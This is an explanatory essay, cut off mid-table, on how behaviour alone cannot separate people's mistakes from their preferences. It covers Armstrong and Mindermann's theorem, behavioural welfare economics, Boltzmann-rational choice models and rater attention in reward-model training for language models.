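*Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020) explains that, under conventional theory, people who can't choose between staying and leaving should on average be equally happy either way, because they should expect the two options to be about equally good. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing decisions. He recommends that anyone who can't decide choose the change.

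This advice applies at most to people like his participants, who were undecided, found his website, and were willing to consult a coin about their marriage or their job. The experiment doesn't show that contented employees should resign, or that people who have already decided to stay are wrong. If people whose change went badly were less willing to answer the follow-up survey, the results would make change look better than it was. Participants also knew what they had done, and some may have talked themselves into being pleased with it.

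Even if the effect is real, happiness after six months may not be what the participants wanted most. A man who leaves his marriage might be happier and still regret what it did to his children. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether people choose the option they expect to make them happiest. They described pairs of options and asked people which one they would choose and which they thought would give them greater well-being. In one pair, the first job paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and the second paid $140,000 but required work at unusual hours.

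People usually said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier, but the exceptions followed a pattern. When Benjamin and colleagues compared options with the same predicted happiness, other factors still helped to explain people's choices, including a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status. If happiness is the standard, someone who takes a better-paid job while expecting it to make her less happy is making a mistake. By Russell's standard she need not be, because she may care about what the money will do for her children.

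*The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, from UCLA Anderson Review, likewise raises the possibility that scientists have misread what people want. The answers don't prove this, since the choices were hypothetical and people may be poor judges of what will make them happy. But they weaken the case for treating the coin-toss results as a measure of regret. Some participants who made no change may have given up happiness for something that mattered more to them. Asking them afterwards wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because people can misjudge in retrospect how unpleasant even a minute in cold water was.

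### Which losses have a price

Dominated insurance plans come closest to letting researchers measure regret in dollars. Alice loses at least $200 a year, and could be losing more if a third plan would suit her even better. Researchers can calculate this minimum because almost everyone prefers paying less for the same cover, and because the menu lists every option. Solved chess positions meet the same conditions. A player who turns a win into a draw loses half a point, at least if the opponent then plays perfectly.

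Afriat's index measures how far a person's choices contradict one another, so a score of 0.88 doesn't mean that she has lost 12 percent of the satisfaction she could have had. The participant who always chooses blue scores 1, even though she may be giving up half of her possible winnings. The index doesn't assume what a person's goal is, but this also means it can't detect when she is pursuing that goal badly. The coin-toss study has the opposite weakness, because it measures success by a goal that people may not share.

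These results can't be combined into one estimate of how irrational people are. They are measured in different units, and the supermarket study gives little reason to expect that someone who chooses well in one setting will choose well in another. The results do support Russell's claim that people often act against their own preferences, even in problems far smaller than choosing how to live. They are much weaker evidence of how large the losses are when the decision is important.

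The chess results suggest that the situation can matter more than the person, so people who rarely make mistakes when shopping might make serious ones when choosing a career. But blunder potential depends on how many of the available options are bad, and nobody knows this for careers. Alice might do about equally well in most of the jobs she would seriously consider. Unlike a player in a three-minute chess game, she can also take months to decide, ask for advice, and leave if she hates the work.

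If she overpays for insurance by $500 a year over a forty-year career, she loses $20,000. Choosing the mine over the library could be a far greater loss, or no loss at all. To find out, a researcher would have to know how her life would have gone at the library and how she would rank it against the life she had.

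## Separating mistakes from preferences

We call Lee Sedol's losing move against AlphaGo a mistake because we assume he wanted to win. A machine that learns preferences from behaviour can't assume this, because it is supposed to find out what people want. At least three explanations predict the same move. Lee may have wanted to win and not searched far enough ahead. He may have wanted to lose and played perfectly. Or he may have wanted nothing, and played the move out of habit because the position looked familiar.

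The machine can't rule out that Lee wanted to lose just by watching him play, even from all his moves. He won one of the five games in the match, which a perfect player who wanted to lose would never do. But he could have wanted to lose and been so bad at it that whenever he looked for a losing move, he found the move he would have played to win. This explanation is absurd, but it predicts every move he made as well as the ordinary one does.

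### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem mathematically. They describe a person by her reward function *R* and her planner *p*, which is the process, flaws included, that turns *R* into her policy π. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour if

*p*(*R*) = π.

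The machine's task is easiest if it already knows the person's policy π, and so can predict what she would do in every situation. It then only has to split π into a planner and a reward function.

Every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any policy π, there is a planner *p* that produces π whatever reward function it receives, so *p*(*R*) = π for every *R*. Lee's games are therefore compatible with a wish to win, to lose, or to arrange the stones in a pleasing pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this result to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without a further assumption.

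If the machine acts on the wrong reward function, the person may lose a great deal. Let μ be the machine's own policy, and let Reg(μ, *R*) be the regret of following μ when the person's reward function is *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for a machine that sees a corrupted version of its reward. Whatever policy μ the machine follows,

max Reg(μ, *R*) over all *R* ≥ ½ · max Reg(μ′, *R*) over all *R* and all policies μ′.

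So for some reward function that the machine can't rule out, its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

For example, suppose that under the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, the best earns 10 and the worst earns −6. If the machine's policy earns 4, its regret is 6. But the person may have the opposite reward function, with the sign of every number changed. The machine then earns −4 when it could have earned 6, so its regret is 10. Whatever policy the machine follows, the two regrets add up to the gap of 16, so at least one of them must be 8 or more.

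This bound is for the worst case. A machine that assigned a very low probability to people wanting the opposite of what they seem to want would have much lower expected regret. But π doesn't justify such a low probability, so the machine would need some other reason for it.

### Why simple explanations don't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the strategy of choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, fails to separate people's mistakes from their preferences. Scientists usually rely on this strategy when their data fit many theories, as they constantly do. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any ten points, but if the points lie on a straight line, we draw the line. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of it. A machine that applies Occam's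 razor typically halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in that program.

They then construct three explanations that are very simple but useless. One combines an indifferent planner, which produces π whatever the person wants, with a reward of zero for everything. Under this explanation, Lee wants nothing and plays from habit.

Another explanation uses a reward function *R*_π that gives 1 for the action π would take and 0 for any other action. A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, then produces exactly π. Under this explanation, Lee wanted to play every move he played, including the one that lost.

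The third explanation reverses the sign of *R*_π, so that the person's own actions earn −1 and all others earn 0, and combines it with an anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest reward. It would mean that Lee hates every move he plays and always picks the one he hates most.

A machine that acted on any of these explanations would be useless or harmful. With zero reward, it would have no reason to choose one action over another. With *R*_π, it would help Lee play the moves he was going to play anyway. With −*R*_π, it would try to stop him from playing any of them.

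The argument that a preference for simplicity leads to such explanations has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a program for a planner and reward function can add a few lines that apply the planner to the reward function and print π. No explanation of π can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for π itself.
2. A few extra lines also turn a program for π into any of the three useless explanations. They are therefore about as short as an explanation of π can be.
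3. A sensible explanation has to contain something more, namely which of the person's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. It is therefore probably longer.
4. A machine that favours short explanations will therefore favour the useless ones.

Step 2 holds even though a sensible explanation, such as "he wants to win and searches a certain number of moves ahead", is much shorter than a list of thousands of moves. The useless explanations can include the same short description. If the shortest program for Lee's moves works by searching ahead for a win, *R*_π can run that program and give 1 to whatever move it outputs. Suppose the shortest program for π has 1,000,000 bits, the extra lines for *R*_π add 100 bits, and the sensible explanation needs 1,000,500 bits. The useless explanation is then 400 bits shorter, so the machine would assign it 2^400 times the probability of the sensible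 one.

Suppose instead that the sensible explanation is as short as any. The machine still can't tell it from its mirror image, which is the Lee who wants to lose and is hopeless at it. For any planner *p*, define the reversed planner −*p* as the one that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

A program for the reversed pair needs little more than two extra minus signs.

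Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other ways of measuring simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Limiting only the reward function's complexity doesn't either, since a reward of zero is as simple as possible, and limiting only the planner's complexity fails because the greedy planner is very simple. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three useless explanations, but one could get around this rule by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

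### Where the argument is informal

The length of a program depends on the programming language. If a language had a one-character command for the sensible explanation of Lee's play, that explanation would be the shortest. There is no agreed test for which languages are reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if conversions like those above add at most *c* bits, for some *c* that seems intuitively small. They prove that in any such language, the useless explanations are within *c* bits of the shortest, and reversing an explanation changes its length by at most *c* bits.

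Even a small *c* can matter, though, because a difference of ten bits makes one explanation about a thousand times as probable as the other. Depending on the language, the machine would assign a fairly high probability to Lee wanting to win or an equally high probability to him wanting to lose. His games provide no reason to choose one language over the other.

Step 3 is only a conjecture, because Armstrong and Mindermann can't precisely define a sensible explanation, by which they mean one that agrees with human judgements about rationality. They think such a definition would probably solve the whole problem. To show how much a sensible explanation must contain, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The explanation has to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than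 for wine.

A full description of behaviour already includes the size of the effect, so this alone doesn't show that the sensible explanation is longer than π. The extra information is which of the prices is the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the answer depends on who is judging. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another, participants disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating mistakes from preferences, though they accept that this isn't proof.

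The conjecture is plausible, but the case against Occam's razor holds without it. The mirror-image result assumes only a reasonable language, and a machine that can't tell what a person wants from the exact opposite can do enormous harm.

### Watching more behaviour

Researchers knew long before this that behaviour doesn't determine rewards. As Armstrong and Mindermann explain, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had divided the older ambiguities into two kinds. One kind is harmless, because doubling all of a person's rewards, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change how she ranks her options.

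The other kind arises because we have watched the person in too few environments, and experiments can reduce it. Suppose a commuter takes the back road instead of the toll motorway. She may dislike tolls or like quiet roads. If the toll ends and she switches to the motorway, an observer who assumes she always chooses optimally can conclude that the toll was keeping her away. Someone who watched an optimal driver under every possible arrangement of roads and tolls could in principle work out her reward function, apart from the harmless differences.

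An observer who doesn't know the commuter's planner can't draw this conclusion. Her move to the motorway also fits a driver who loves paying tolls and reliably picks the road she likes less. Further experiments won't rule out this explanation, because the machine in the theorem already has data on what she would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he had the unlikely hand. Alice reasons well in both cases, even though she wants to win in the first and lose in the second.

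We could find out which is right by watching her play when she can see Bob's cards. But this works only because we assume, almost without noticing, that people pursue what they want when they know the relevant facts.

Looking inside Alice's head might also help, although a brain doesn't come with labelled variables as a computer program does. If Alice were a program that estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when it was above one half, we would conclude that she wanted the money. If the program estimated her chance from Bob's behaviour and called when it was below one half, we would conclude that she wanted Bob to win. Both conclusions would rely on the names a programmer had given the variables.

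### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano (2015), an AI alignment researcher, discusses the same difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any series of observations. The "easy" problem is to produce a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano considers it wide open even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

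Machine learning doesn't solve the problem by itself because models are usually trained to predict accurately. A perfectly accurate model of Lee would play his losing move. To help him play better, a machine must distinguish the parts of his behaviour to keep from the parts to discard, which requires a model of his mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of mistakes "the main affair". He doubts that writing down all the ways people fall short of their goals would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

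He makes an exception for narrow tasks, in which people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Driving from one place to another may be such a task, but he doubts the same approach would work for designing a city. If thousands of families move to distant suburbs, a machine planning the city would have to decide whether they value gardens more than time or have underestimated how much they will hate the drive, and it would plan a very different city in each case.

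Christiano also warns that there may be no good answer. If we ask what the human brain is optimising, the most principled answer is probably something like reproductive success, which isn't what most people mean when they say what they want. He thinks progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

### What people assume about one another

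People seem to separate mistakes from preferences every day. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that we can infer people's goals even from actions that fail, which allows us to help them. If a man keeps pushing a door marked "pull", anyone who sees him knows that he wants to get through it.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and add that their theorem applies to human observers as well as machines. If people often agree in their judgements about one another, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A machine could use the same assumptions if somebody built them in. The hope is that a few of them would let it learn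 the rest from data.

Agreement doesn't guarantee that the assumptions are right. Teachers who all believe that silent students are bored will agree with one another, but they may all be mistaken. Checking by asking the students also requires an assumption. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, speech is another kind of action, so π already includes everything Lee would say in interviews. If he wants to lose and is very bad at it, he may be equally bad at describing what he wants.

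Once we assume something about how people talk, what they tell us becomes evidence. Suppose a machine considers it equally likely that Lee wanted to win and that he wanted to lose. It also assumes that he would claim to have wanted to win with probability 0.95 if he did, and 0.2 if he didn't. When he makes the claim, the probability that he wanted to win rises to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.2) ≈ 83 percent.

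If the machine had assumed that he was equally likely to make the claim either way, it would have learned nothing from it.

Regret and corrections can count as evidence in the same way. If Lee sees AlphaGo's reply and wishes he had played elsewhere, we trust his later judgement because he now knows more. A machine built on this assumption could collect cases in which people changed their minds after learning something, then look for similar errors in cases where nobody had complained.

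But people's later judgements aren't always better. The students who had been through both cold-water trials knew what each was like, and most still chose the one with more pain. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions. They also describe an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after the researchers argued for one side. A designer has to decide when to trust what people say, and observing their behaviour can't settle that without further assumptions.

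The theorem therefore shows that a machine can't learn what people want if its only assumption is a preference for simplicity. Nobody builds a machine that assumes so little. Even a designer who treats mistakes as random noise has ruled out the possibility that Lee wants to lose and is very bad at it, since random mistakes would not make him play so well.

### The inner rational agent

Economists face the same problem when they judge people's welfare from their choices, because the choices sometimes contradict one another. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009) describes one common approach, in which economists assume that people have well-defined objectives and try to infer them from choices that are not fully coherent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, these economists are trying to recover *R* from the policy of a person with a flawed planner.

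The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls separating people's mistakes from their preferences "preference purification." For example, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who made "nudges" famous, want to help people make the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) accept in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this makes sense in some cases. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who buys the same amount at a higher price has made a mistake, because we can safely assume that she would rather pay less. The dominated health plans are similar.

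Their doubts concern choices like those in an experiment that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported in 1990. Some students received a coffee mug and said at which prices they would sell it. Others had no mug and said, for each of the same prices, whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Both groups would leave with either a mug or some money, so they faced the same options. But the median seller valued the mug at $7.12, and the median chooser at $3.12. Being told that the mug is already yours is hardly a good reason to value it more than twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

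Infante and colleagues give another example from an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, the workers were more likely to choose something unhealthy when choosing in the late afternoon, when most would have been hungrier, than after lunch.

Psychologists call such contradictions preference reversals. In the classic example, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971, people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the bet they turned down. One explanation is that people often have no settled preference until somebody asks, and then construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. The effect of social security numbers on prices fits this explanation well, since the digits have nothing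 to do with how much someone wants chocolate.

Preference reversals don't prove that people construct their preferences, though. A student may have a settled value of $5 for the mug but give a higher figure when thinking about losing it and a lower one when thinking about gaining money. An explanation without a settled value can predict the same answers, so choosing between the two raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

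Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell that causes mistakes. The economist tries to work out what the agent wants. They object that nobody has explained how this agent forms its preferences, or why those preferences should be complete and consistent.

They test this view with a thought experiment. In a cafeteria, Joe chooses cake if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is there. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but perfect attention, information, memory, reasoning and self-control, and the question is whether he would choose the same food regardless of how it was displayed. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But if these facts don't settle which is better for him, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front. He could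 force himself to rank them, but the ranking would be arbitrary and hardly a preference that Joe had all along.

Leonard Savage's response to a famous puzzle of Maurice Allais shows how someone might settle such a conflict. People choose between these gambles:

- Gamble 1 gives $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 gives a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
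- Gamble 3 gives an 11 percent chance of $500,000. Gamble 4 gives a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000.

Many people prefer 1 to 2 and 4 to 3. No utility function allows both preferences, because the difference in expected utility is the same in each case:

EU(1) − EU(2) = EU(3) − EU(4) = 0.11 · U($500,000) − 0.10 · U($2,500,000) − 0.01 · U($0).

Savage himself first had both preferences. He then imagined a simpler choice, between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000, and found that he preferred the certain sum. He concluded that he should prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4, and that his earlier preference had been an error. Infante and colleagues don't object to his changing his mind, but they see no reason to think this was the only correct way to do it. Someone else might have kept the preference for gamble 4 and switched from gamble 1 to gamble 2. An observer who knew only the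 original choices couldn't tell which one the person would later call a mistake.

In *The Econ within or the Econ above*, Beck (2023) replies that purification doesn't need an inner rational agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. He argues that economists can explain the idea of purified preferences in terms of structural rationality. This answers the complaint about psychology, but Savage's case remains difficult because the two sets of preferences he could have adopted are equally coherent.

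Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey about treatments. Because she has to decide something, she can adjust the answers to fit a consistent model without claiming to have found what the patient really wanted. A machine could likewise treat a person's reward function as a working summary that may have to change.

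Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine can't find a person's reward function from behaviour alone. Infante and colleagues doubt that a person always has one. Their doubt is strong when someone is choosing between cake and fruit, and perhaps when someone is choosing between lives they can't rank. It is weak in Lee's case, because he surely wanted to win before he saw the question framed in any way.

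### Ranking only what choices agree on

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose ranking options by people's choices without looking for the preferences behind them. They note that Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin have argued that choices alone can't identify preferences. In Bernheim and Rangel's method, option *x* ranks above option *y*, written *x* P\* *y*, if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, however the choice is presented. If presentation or timing changes what the person chooses, the two options may have no ranking.

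Suppose Alice wouldn't sell a mug she owns for less than $7, but if she didn't own one, she would choose any sum above $3 over a mug. Bernheim and Rangel's method ranks $8 above the mug and the mug above $2, because she makes those choices whether or not she owns the mug. It doesn't rank the mug against $5, because her choice between them changes with ownership, so an adviser doesn't have to decide which choice is the mistake.

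Their ranking never runs in a circle, even if the person's choices between pairs do. Take the person who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain and pineapple to sausage. Offered all three, she has to choose one, say plain. Sausage then doesn't rank above plain, because she chose plain when sausage was available. Plain still ranks above pineapple and pineapple above sausage, but neither plain nor sausage ranks above the other. Choosing either of the other two pizzas would also have broken the circle. The same reasoning works for any number of options, provided we know or can predict what she would choose from all of them together.

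Bernheim and Rangel prove that their method ranks more options than any other that never overrules a person's choices. Its ranking is close to the one standard economics would give if those choices conflict only a little, but it may rank almost nothing if they conflict badly.

This respect for choice becomes a weakness when someone makes the same mistake every time. A commuter who always overestimates the time on the motorway never takes it, so the back road ranks above it. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an adviser to leave out choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. The adviser might learn of the misunderstanding from a brain scan, a simple test of what the person knew, or the person's statement that she had overlooked something. For example, if a player admits that he never saw his opponent's reply, the adviser has a good reason to ignore his move.

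According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, an advantage of the method is that it avoids "potentially unverifiable assumptions" about people's objectives and how these lead to choices. An adviser who leaves out choices loses part of this advantage, because she needs the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind to decide that an admission or a brain scan discredits a choice. Bernheim and Rangel want economists to state such judgements openly and, where possible, defend them with objective criteria.

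Asking people which of their choices should count doesn't always help. Bernheim and Rangel consider someone who prefers *y* to *x* the day before and *x* to *y* when the time comes. If we ask her in advance which choice to respect, her answer can't show whether she judges better in advance, because she is giving that answer in advance too. Suppose that after lunch a worker orders an apple for next week, but would have ordered a Mars bar if asked at five o'clock. Unless an assistant has grounds for ignoring one of these choices, it can't use them to rank the two snacks, and it will need some other reason for ordering either.

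## Treating mistakes as random noise

Since behaviour alone can't show which choices were mistakes, the designer of an assistant has to assume something about how people go wrong. The most common assumption is that people tend to choose what is better for them and miss it at random, more often when the options are close in value. Researchers call this human model Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used a formula of the same form for the energies of molecules. The probability that a person chooses option *a* is

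P(*a*) = exp(β · U(*a*)) / Σ exp(β · U(*b*)), summed over all options *b*,

where U(*a*) is the value of *a* to her and β is the rationality parameter. If β is zero, she chooses at random. As β grows, she becomes almost certain to take the best option. In a series of choices, the expected reward from taking an action and then choosing well replaces U.

With only two options, *x* and *y*, the formula becomes

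P(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [U(*x*) − U(*y*)])).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. With β = 1, a person picks the better option 73 percent of the time if it is better by 1, 88 percent if it is better by 2, and 99.3 percent if it is better by 5.

An observer can use the formula to infer values from choices. The log odds of a choice, ln(P / (1 − P)), equal β times the difference in value. If someone picks *x* 73 times in 100, the log odds are ln(73/27), or about 1, so at β = 1 the observer concludes that the value of *x* is higher by about 1.

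The choices depend only on the product of β and the difference in reward between the options. A careful person with a weak preference and a careless person with a strong one can therefore behave identically. Designers often set β to 1, so the learned rewards are the real ones multiplied by the true β. This does no harm as long as the same β applies to every choice.

### From Luce to language models

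The general formula goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce's book *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). Decision Science News explains that his choice axiom leads to a "ratio rule", in which every option has a positive strength and people choose it with probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. Setting each strength to exp(β · U) gives the Boltzmann formula. Because every strength is positive, even an absurd option has some chance of being chosen. Horan's *Extended Luce Rules* calls Luce's rule the classical model of random choice and studies how to extend it to options that people never choose.

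The ratio rule also implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Suppose a commuter is equally happy with the train and a red bus, and takes each half the time. The company then adds a blue bus. The rule now gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so adding a bus that differs only in color raises her predicted chance of taking a bus from one half to two thirds.

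Economists later derived the same formula from random errors. In their account, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes it, a person's impression of each option is its true value plus a random error, and she picks the option that seems better. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, her choices between two options obey the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

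Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to whole routes. Earlier methods looked for a reward function that made the observed route better than every alternative by a clear margin. If drivers sometimes choose badly, there may be no such function. Ziebart and colleagues instead looked for probabilities over all possible routes that matched the drivers' habits on average, such as how many miles they drove on interstates and how often they turned left. Many sets of probabilities do this. They chose the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the match allows and so adds no preference that the data don't require. It has the Boltzmann form:

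P(route) = exp(reward of route) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To find the rewards, the algorithm compares the drivers with its own predictions. If they make fewer left turns than it expects, it lowers the reward for left turns and tries again. A foolish detour makes a reward function less probable under this model but doesn't rule it out.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On 7,403 trips held out from training, its most likely route matched an average of 78.8 percent of the distance the driver took. The average was 75.3 percent for the margin method and 72.4 percent for the fastest route. Another method, which applied the Boltzmann formula at every junction instead of to whole routes, averaged 77.7 percent when the researchers used its learned penalties to pick the route with the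 lowest total penalty.

The two ways of adding noise can lead to different conclusions about what a driver wants. Suppose there are three equally good routes, and two of them share their first road. The whole-route model predicts that a driver will take each route a third of the time. The junction model predicts an even split at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50 percent and the other two get 25 percent each. If the driver takes each route a third of the time, fitting the junction model with β = 1 makes the shared road look better by ln 2, or about 0.7. But if the two routes that share a road differ only in which side of a car park they pass, the whole-route model makes the same mistake as the ratio rule with the buses, because it counts them as two separate options.

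*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines the method with neural networks and lists the ability to handle imperfect demonstrations among its main benefits. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still includes the method.

Developers of language models use the two-option version to train their reward models. For every comparison, they adjust the scores *r* to reduce

−ln P(chosen over rejected) = ln(1 + exp(−β · [*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)])).

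This penalty is large when the reward model scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one. Dong and colleagues describe the usual design, in which a pretrained language model turns the request and the answer into a list of numbers, and a small final layer turns that list into the score.

### When errors average out

Suppose the better of two roads is worth 1 more to a commuter, and β is 1. Each morning she misjudges each road by a random amount, so she takes the worse one 27 percent of the time. An observer who uses the right model can estimate the difference as 1, with a standard error of about 0.23 after 100 mornings and about 0.02 after 10,000. Her frequent mistakes don't stop the observer from learning what she wants, because they don't favour either road more than the model predicts.

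*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reports the largest practical test. Its method improved on hand-tuned penalties by a relative 15.9 percent for car trips and 24.1 percent for moped and scooter trips. For mopeds and scooters, the predicted route exactly matched the one people took in about 56 trips out of 100, up from 45, though Google had data for these vehicles only in some regions.

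Only part of this gain comes from allowing for mistakes. The researchers compared several methods on car trips in nine test cities. With a simple reward function, a method that assumed drivers always take the best route matched 42.4 percent of trips, slightly fewer than the hand-tuned penalties did, while the maximum-entropy method matched 45.2 percent. With a much richer reward function that included a separate term for every stretch of road, the two methods matched 46.8 and 50.1 percent. The noise assumption therefore added about three percentage points, and the richer reward function added between four and five.

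The best method reached 50.3 percent. It allowed for noise over the next ten stretches of road and assumed that the driver would take the best route from there. The researchers suggest that people may do something similar, considering many routes nearby and approximating the rest. But the method beat the maximum-entropy method by only 0.2 points, which is weak evidence that drivers think this way.

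Both research groups also cleaned their data. Ziebart and colleagues discarded about 30 percent of the taxi trips because they were too short, too circular or too noisy. The Google researchers removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length. Someone who is badly lost may well drive in a loop, so the cleaning probably removed some of the worst mistakes before the researchers fitted the noise model.

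### Giving in to temptation

Tom wants to be asleep by midnight. Nine nights in ten he stays up watching videos instead, and he regrets it every morning. At β = 1, a machine that watches his nights concludes that he prefers the videos by

ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

More data makes the machine more confident in this conclusion. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, that Tom prefers the videos by 2.2 or that he prefers sleep by 2.2, and starts with even odds. Every night he stays up multiplies the odds in favour of videos by 9, and every early night divides them by 9. After ten nights, nine of them late, the odds are 9^8 to 1, or about 43 million to 1. After thirty nights with the same proportion of late nights, they are about 10^23 to 1.

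Changing β doesn't help. For any positive β, the machine infers that Tom prefers the videos, by 22 at β = 0.1 and by 0.22 at β = 10. With β = 0 it learns nothing. A negative β would give the right answer by treating Tom as someone who tends to pick what he likes less, but his choices fit a positive β equally well. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image problem again.

Other behaviour might reveal the error. Suppose Tom installs an app that locks his phone at midnight for 30 nights. If he would otherwise have watched videos on 27 of them, and prefers videos by 2.2 a night, the lock lowers his total reward by about 59. At β = 1, the odds against his installing it are about 10^26 to 1. A machine that checks its predictions could take the installation as a sign that its human model is misspecified, meaning that it doesn't match how Tom chooses. A machine that only adjusts its reward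 estimates will settle on a compromise that fits neither his nights nor the lock well.

### Differences that raters miss

People who compare a chatbot's answers may also err in the same direction, if only because they haven't noticed what is wrong with one of them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes such comparisons with the formula

ℓ = η + βΔ.

Here ℓ is the log odds that a rater chooses the first answer, and Δ is how much better she would find that answer than the second if she considered everything relevant. The attention multiplier β replaces the rationality parameter and can vary between pairs of answers. The default η is a bias that doesn't depend on Δ, such as a tendency to choose whichever answer comes first on the screen.

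Xing takes the idea from rational inattention, an economic theory that says people acquire information only when it is worth the cost. In this theory, β is 1 divided by the cost of information. The formula follows exactly from the theory only under special conditions. In other cases, Xing uses it as a simplification.

The formula separates two reasons why raters might split almost evenly. Two cake recipes may be about equally good, with Δ = 0.1 and β = 1. Or one of two draft contracts may have a serious flaw in the small print, with Δ = 2 and β = 0.05 because few raters read that far. In both cases ℓ is 0.1, and raters choose the better option 52.5 percent of the time. A reward model that assumes β = 1 for every comparison gives the two contracts nearly equal scores. Xing warns that this confusion matters most for safety, because answers that do subtle harm are often hard to check.

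Collecting more labels is an expensive solution. Xing derives the minimum number of labels needed to decide which of two answers is better, assuming that there is no default and that the size of the difference is known. Keeping the chance of error to 5 percent takes at least 325 labels for the contracts. If raters were attentive enough to raise β to 1, the minimum would be two. When the signal is weak, halving attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed, so paying a few raters to read the small print may be better than hiring hundreds who don't read it.

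#### How right majorities produce a wrong ranking

If each answer has a single score, the log odds have to add up. When A's log odds over B are 1 and B's over C are 2, A's over C must be 3. Put another way, they must cancel out around a loop:

ℓ(A over B) + ℓ(B over C) + ℓ(C over A) = 0.

Xing proves that a set of scores can reproduce the log odds exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, as differences in height do when a walker returns to her starting point. They always do if β is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, but they generally don't if β varies.

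Xing gives an example with three answers whose true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. B and C might be short answers that differ by one glaring error, while A is long and takes effort to compare with either. There are no defaults. With one choice of numbers that fits the example, the comparisons come out as follows:

| Comparison | True difference | β | Log odds | Share choosing the better answer |
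|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A with C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B with C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

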